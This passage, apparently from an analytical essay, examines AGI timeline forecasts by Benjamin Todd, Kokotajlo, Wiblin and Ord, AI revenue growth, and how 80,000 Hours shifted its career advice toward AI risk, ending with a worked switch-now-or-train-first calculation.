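AI could also relieve the shortage of researchers by doing the research itself, which would start Todd's feedback loop. His forecast of when the loop will take off relies on the AI Futures Project, whose simplest model has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as productive. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of spring 2028.

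The date depends more on how fast the productivity gain from AI doubles than on how large it is today. If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as productive today, the date is about a year later. If the gain doubles every ten months instead of five, the date moves to early 2030.

Both inputs rely on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Kokotajlo assumes that the staff exaggerate, but that the exaggeration isn't growing. METR (2026) doubted similar evidence in its May review of an Anthropic risk report. It thought the company's survey of model use revealed little about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is all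 Todd's third step requires.

However, the jump in capabilities that came with Mythos does not seem to have been a first product of the loop. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI.

By July, Anthropic was reporting that AI significantly sped up its research and that Claude wrote 80% of its code. Wiblin counted this among his reasons for expecting AGI sooner. In October, 80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern.

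These are the companies' own accounts, and writing code is only part of AI research. Wiblin points out that coding takes up less and less of the staff's time as AI takes it over. A loop also needs each round of better AI to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

Wiblin doubts that anyone knows how strong the effect would be. If experiments are waiting for chips, Anthropic could replace its entire staff with AI and only double the speed of its research. Or research might go 10 or 20 times faster. The chip shortage therefore weakens both halves of Todd's either/or, because it slows ordinary progress after 2029 and could also hold back the loop that is supposed to keep progress going.

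### Revenue

One forum reader in 2025 thought the companies' own revenue forecasts contradicted their talk of AGI, because the forecasts were far lower than the phrase "AGI by 2027" would lead someone to expect. OpenAI expected revenue of $100–120 billion in 2029 and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027, while Microsoft's revenue was already about $250 billion a year.

Todd replied that revenue would lag behind capabilities. He expected it to grow two- to fourfold a year, mostly from programming, while companies used their best AI for research, and to explode only after that research had succeeded. He admitted that the $100 billion figure for 2029 was harder to explain, and suggested that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe a higher one. Another reader asked whether this meant OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI was near and lying when it implied otherwise.

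Revenue soon exceeded both the projections and Todd's own forecast. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion. By October, the leading AI companies together were at about $100 billion, a level OpenAI had expected to reach on its own in 2029. Their combined revenue grew 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. Wiblin put Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70%, up from 38% a year earlier, which leaves more money to spend on training.

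Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explained that OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x. Some of the acceleration therefore comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, which would speed up total growth even if neither company grew faster. Growth was running at 8x a year when he wrote in early 2026, so the 5.5x he reported in October was a slowdown.

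In the rewrite, Todd extrapolates revenue to AGI. He guesses that AI able to do most remote work would earn around $10 trillion a year, just under a tenth of the world economy. Growing to that level from $100 billion would take 4.2 years at 3x a year or 2.7 years at 5.5x, which gives a date between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. But the $10 trillion target is only an order-of-magnitude guess, and few trends last through another hundredfold increase. By the same method, Anthropic's growth in early 2026 would have made its revenue equal to world GDP by early 2028. The revenue figures are better support for a more modest claim, that AI can pay for its next few rounds of training. They are enough to answer the 2025 objection, but not to establish that AI can do most remote work.

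### The odds

In March 2025 Todd gave roughly even odds to his two futures, transformative AI by around 2030 or a slowdown, and said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day. In October 2026 he put 40% on a fast scenario (transformative AI in the next few years), 30% on a medium one (later, but before 2036) and 30% on everything else. He said each figure could easily move by 25 percentage points.

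Todd's earlier 50% and his new 40% are not directly comparable. The new fast scenario seems to end in 2029, after which he expects progress to slow, whereas the old category ran to "around 2030". The new medium scenario includes cases he might earlier have counted on either side. The new odds also leave out a major pause, and there is less time left. If both fast categories end with 2029, 50% over nearly five years and 40% over a little more than three work out to similar chances per year, about 13% and 15%.

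The new odds also don't fit well with the idea of a peak. If the fast scenario doesn't happen, Todd gives AI a 50% chance of becoming transformative by the end of 2035, or about 11% a year for six years, which is only modestly below 15%. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2030 instead, the yearly chance doesn't fall at all. His numbers are too rough to rely on heavily, but they suggest that the early 2030s matter nearly as much as the late 2020s.

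Wiblin gave no percentages for his dates. He considered 2028 a plausible date for fully automated AI research but still saw "a very real chance" of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s.

Ord's forecast is further from Todd's. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, he defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance within five years, which implies between 10% and 20% by the end of 2029, compared with Todd's 40%. His main reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that nearly all the others are wrong. He points out that even Kokotajlo, whom many associate with 2027, left a 10% chance that AI would not match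 top experts until after 2050. In July, according to the podcast page *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought that transformative AI was probably a decade away and that AI self-improvement might not work at all.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize and formerly of Epoch AI, has some of the longest timelines among people who follow the field closely. Ord gives Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work as 2045. In a 2025 podcast debate, Erdil said that economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was about 35 years away. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. The benchmark results of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against his view. Revenue is stronger evidence, because customers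 are paying for work they want done, but $100 billion is still only about a thousandth of the world economy.

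## How the forecast shaped the career advice

### The March 2025 shift

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also produced new material on pandemics, nuclear weapons, factory farming and global health. On 20 March 2025, Niel Bowerman announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the charity would now focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well.

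80,000 Hours changed its articles most. For the foreseeable future it would write new ones only if they helped AI go better, though the old ones would stay online. About 12 of the podcast's 38 episodes in 2024 had been about AI, and staff planned to raise the share to roughly 80% over two years. The job board kept its other vacancies but set a higher bar for them, mostly in global health, animal welfare and climate. One-to-one advising changed least, because advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. Staff were to judge work by how much it would help AI go better, not by how closely it was related to AI, so some work on pandemics and nuclear weapons still qualified.

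Short timelines explain the timing of the shift better than its direction, because AI was already 80,000 Hours' top priority. Staff had come to think AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and that they had only a short time to influence it before laws and norms were fixed.

Todd's article can't have persuaded 80,000 Hours to change its strategy, at least not in its published form, because it came out after the announcement. In the forum version of the announcement, 80,000 Hours promised a fuller defence of the 2030 claim later and pointed to the Metaculus forecast, Epoch AI's work on the limits to scaling, the views of company insiders, and a report by Zershaaneh Qureshi, who was about to join the staff. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version on its own site, replaced that list with a link to Todd's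 article. Chana Messinger, a new member of staff, said the charity had been discussing such a change for more than a year. The article therefore supplied the public case for a view the organisation already held. Todd may well have influenced his colleagues before it was published, but the dates alone can't establish that.

### How readers responded

The charity is one of the main ways into effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many forum readers were upset. One reader, who worked on AI full-time, thought there was too much uncertainty for a charity with such a broad audience to bet on a single cause. The reader also noted that shorter timelines don't by themselves make AGI more dangerous. This leaves a gap in the case for the shift, which depends on how risky AGI is as well as when it arrives. Arden Koehler, who runs the charity's website, accepted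 that the audience might shrink. She thought the charity could still do more good by telling people what it believed, because some careers have far more impact than others.

Others asked why the charity hadn't started a separate organisation for AI and kept the old one as it was. Koehler's main reason was that the charity exists to tell people which problems it thinks matter most. She also said that a separate organisation would take a lot of time and work when the shift was urgent. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending students to the charity for advice, since they might care about other causes. Another reader preferred the new openness to an appearance of neutrality.

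One reader objected to the Metaculus forecast because its definition of AGI leaves out long projects. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI, and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. The forecast is fair evidence that opinion had changed, but it doesn't help much in judging whether 2030 is the right date.

Some readers saw no safe way to build AGI and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for a halt. One said the charity had already done harm by encouraging people to join AI companies. Staff replied that they were less pessimistic than these readers about the outcome, and thought it less likely that the whole world could be persuaded to stop.

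untanglerfish, a forum user, suggested a commitment to go back to the broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The announcement contained no such threshold. It promised only that staff would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, and warned that they would need a good deal of evidence to change course. Koehler conceded that slow progress would hurt the charity's reputation, but added that it would probably be better for the world. When a critic later accused the charity of declaring the search for the best cause finished, Koehler replied that organisations have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at.

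### From a forecast to a decision

Todd argues that a sizeable chance of AGI is enough to act on, just as people would refuse to board a plane if 30% of experts expected it to explode, even if the rest disagreed.

The plane analogy shows why people needn't wait for a consensus, or for AGI by 2030 to become more likely than not. It also makes the exact figure less important, since most passengers would stay off at 10% too. But staying off a plane delays a passenger by a few hours and is certain to protect them from the explosion. Someone who changes career may give up income and years of training, turn out to be worse at the new job, and make no difference to the risk. The explosion also represents two events, AGI arriving and AGI going badly, and a timeline gives the odds only of AGI arriving.

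On 29 April 2025, Todd asked his Substack readers, "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?" 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* gives reasons to change careers. It says advanced AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and could lead to war, to a small group seizing power or to people losing control altogether. Fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on reducing these dangers, so one more person makes a big difference.

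The article also makes switching careers sound quick and easy to reverse. It says people can often find a job after about 100 hours of reading and conversations, and that someone with a quantitative background can reach the technical forefront in under a year. It argues that if transformative AI comes within five years, those who switched will have helped with one of the most important transitions in history, and if it doesn't, they can return to their old path having learned about a technology that will matter anyway.

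How much someone risks by switching careers depends on the career they leave. A programmer can probably return after two years, while a doctor who leaves specialist training might not get the place back. Getting one of the recommended jobs may also be harder than the article suggests. A year later, Todd said that many of them were very competitive.

The conclusion is more careful than the Substack headline. Todd wants almost everyone interested in doing good to seriously consider the switch, but he makes exceptions for people who can't move now, who fit another job far better, or who doubt they would know how to help. The plane analogy omits these considerations. In the summary of its AGI careers guide, 80,000 Hours advises people who can't change jobs to donate, spread clear thinking about the issue, or prepare for a later move.

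Todd had another reason for opening the guide with timelines. A forum reader asked what the article was for, since its most obvious use seemed to be betting on markets. Todd replied that, in his experience, nothing was more likely to make people take AI risk seriously than believing powerful AI might come soon. He accepted that the message could also attract people to building AGI, but expected the guide to add proportionally more to the safety workforce. Finding the forecast this useful gave him some incentive to favour it, which is a reason to check his argument closely. Todd said he would rather be open about what he thinks than try to control the message.

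In a June newsletter, 80,000 Hours (2025) presented the case for longer timelines. It pointed out that scaling had mostly helped with clearly defined tasks, that researchers such as François Chollet think AGI needs new ideas, and that neither markets nor governments were behaving as if an upheaval was close. The charity kept its advice anyway, arguing that even many sceptics expect AGI within a couple of decades and that the problems could take a lot of work to solve.

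Someone who expects AGI in twenty years still has a good reason to work on AI risk, but much less reason to switch this year, because they could train for five years first.

### Three scenarios in place of one bet

By May 2026 Todd was giving different advice to different people. He had just written a book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which offers a method for choosing a career whatever problem the reader cares about. His own top picks are still AI problems, namely loss of control and the concentration of power. When Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed him for the charity's podcast on 7 May, he described three scenarios:

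- AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030.
- Shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out, further scaling becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

Todd told 80,000 Hours that some people think everyone should plan for the fastest AGI scenario. They argue that the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would count for more, and that anyone who guessed wrong could find something else to do later. Todd's counterexample was a student who has just started college. If AGI arrived in 2029, the student might not have graduated, but after ten years in government they might be 10 or even 100 times more able to help. Todd concluded that young people should generally plan for the middle scenario,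 while established people, who would gain less from more training, can concentrate on the fast one.

Todd put the best year to aim for where the curve of a person's rising ability crosses the curve of the falling value of each person's work. This isn't quite right, because the curves measure different things, so where they cross depends on the units. If impact is ability multiplied by the value of the work, it peaks when ability grows at the same percentage rate as the value falls. Someone whose ability grows 30% a year should keep training as long as the value falls by less than 30% a year.

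Todd's practical plan starts with about three months of reading, talking to people in the field, applying for jobs and fellowships, and producing a piece of work to show employers. He advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or in another cause. Many of the jobs aren't technical. Organisations told the charity that they were short of people for operations, and Todd also lists communications and policy. One of his examples is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and went on to lead AI policy at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

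He also recommended political work, because he wants a pause of a year or two if AI begins to accelerate its own development, and doubts that companies would stop voluntarily. Wiblin had decided in 2023 not to sign an open letter calling for a pause, but in the episode that appeared on the forum in August 2026, he said the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the drawbacks, and called for limits on dangerous research practices. These positions fall well short of the halt that some forum readers had demanded in 2025, but the charity's best-known figures now want to change the timeline as well as prepare for it.

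### An illustration: switch now or train first?

In a hypothetical case, someone at the start of 2027 can either take a junior job in AI safety or train for five years first. In October 2026, Todd put the odds at 40% for a fast scenario, 30% for a medium one and 30% for everything else. This example assumes that in the fast scenario AI becomes transformative by the end of 2029, that the medium scenario's probability is spread evenly over 2030–2035, and that only work done before AI becomes transformative counts.

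If a person who switches now has an effectiveness of 1 in every scenario, training first is the better choice only when it makes them more than twice as effective. A person who trains first is ready in 2032, which is too late for all of the fast scenario and a third of the medium one, so they have a 50% chance of being in time. The break-even point changes a lot under other assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Training wins if it multiplies effectiveness by more than |
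|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Fast scenario 25 points more likely, slow 25 points less | 4 |
| Fast scenario 25 points less likely, slow 25 points more | 1.3 |
| Work counts three times as much in the fast scenario | 3.6 |
| The slow scenario doesn't count | 3.5 |
| Whoever switches now is twice as effective by 2032, through experience | 3 |
| Training takes two years, with the fast scenario spread evenly over 2027–2029 | 1.4 |

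Changes of 25 points, Todd's own margin of error, are enough on their own to reverse the answer for someone who expects training to triple their effectiveness. A successful slowdown of the kind Wiblin wants would also favour training, because it would make the fast scenario less likely. Two years of training is much easier to justify than five. A low chance of getting a job immediately matters less than it seems, because someone who applies and gets no offers can start training a few months later.

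Todd's figure for the government official has a bigger effect than any of these changes. If ten years of training made someone ten times as effective, it could come too late in 70% of cases and still be worth three times as much as switching now (0.3 × 10 = 3). But this assumes that the person reaches an influential position, and that someone who went straight into AI safety would learn nothing in the same ten years. Todd's own experience suggests that the second assumption is wrong. Around 2016 the charity told readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. He kept building the effective altruism movement instead, and now almost wishes he had followed the advice, because many people who followed it now hold senior posts in the field. Switching now is usually better, even on fairly long timelines, if people can gain most of the relevant skill on the job, but a young person may do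 better to train, even on short timelines, if the skill comes only from years in government or a laboratory.
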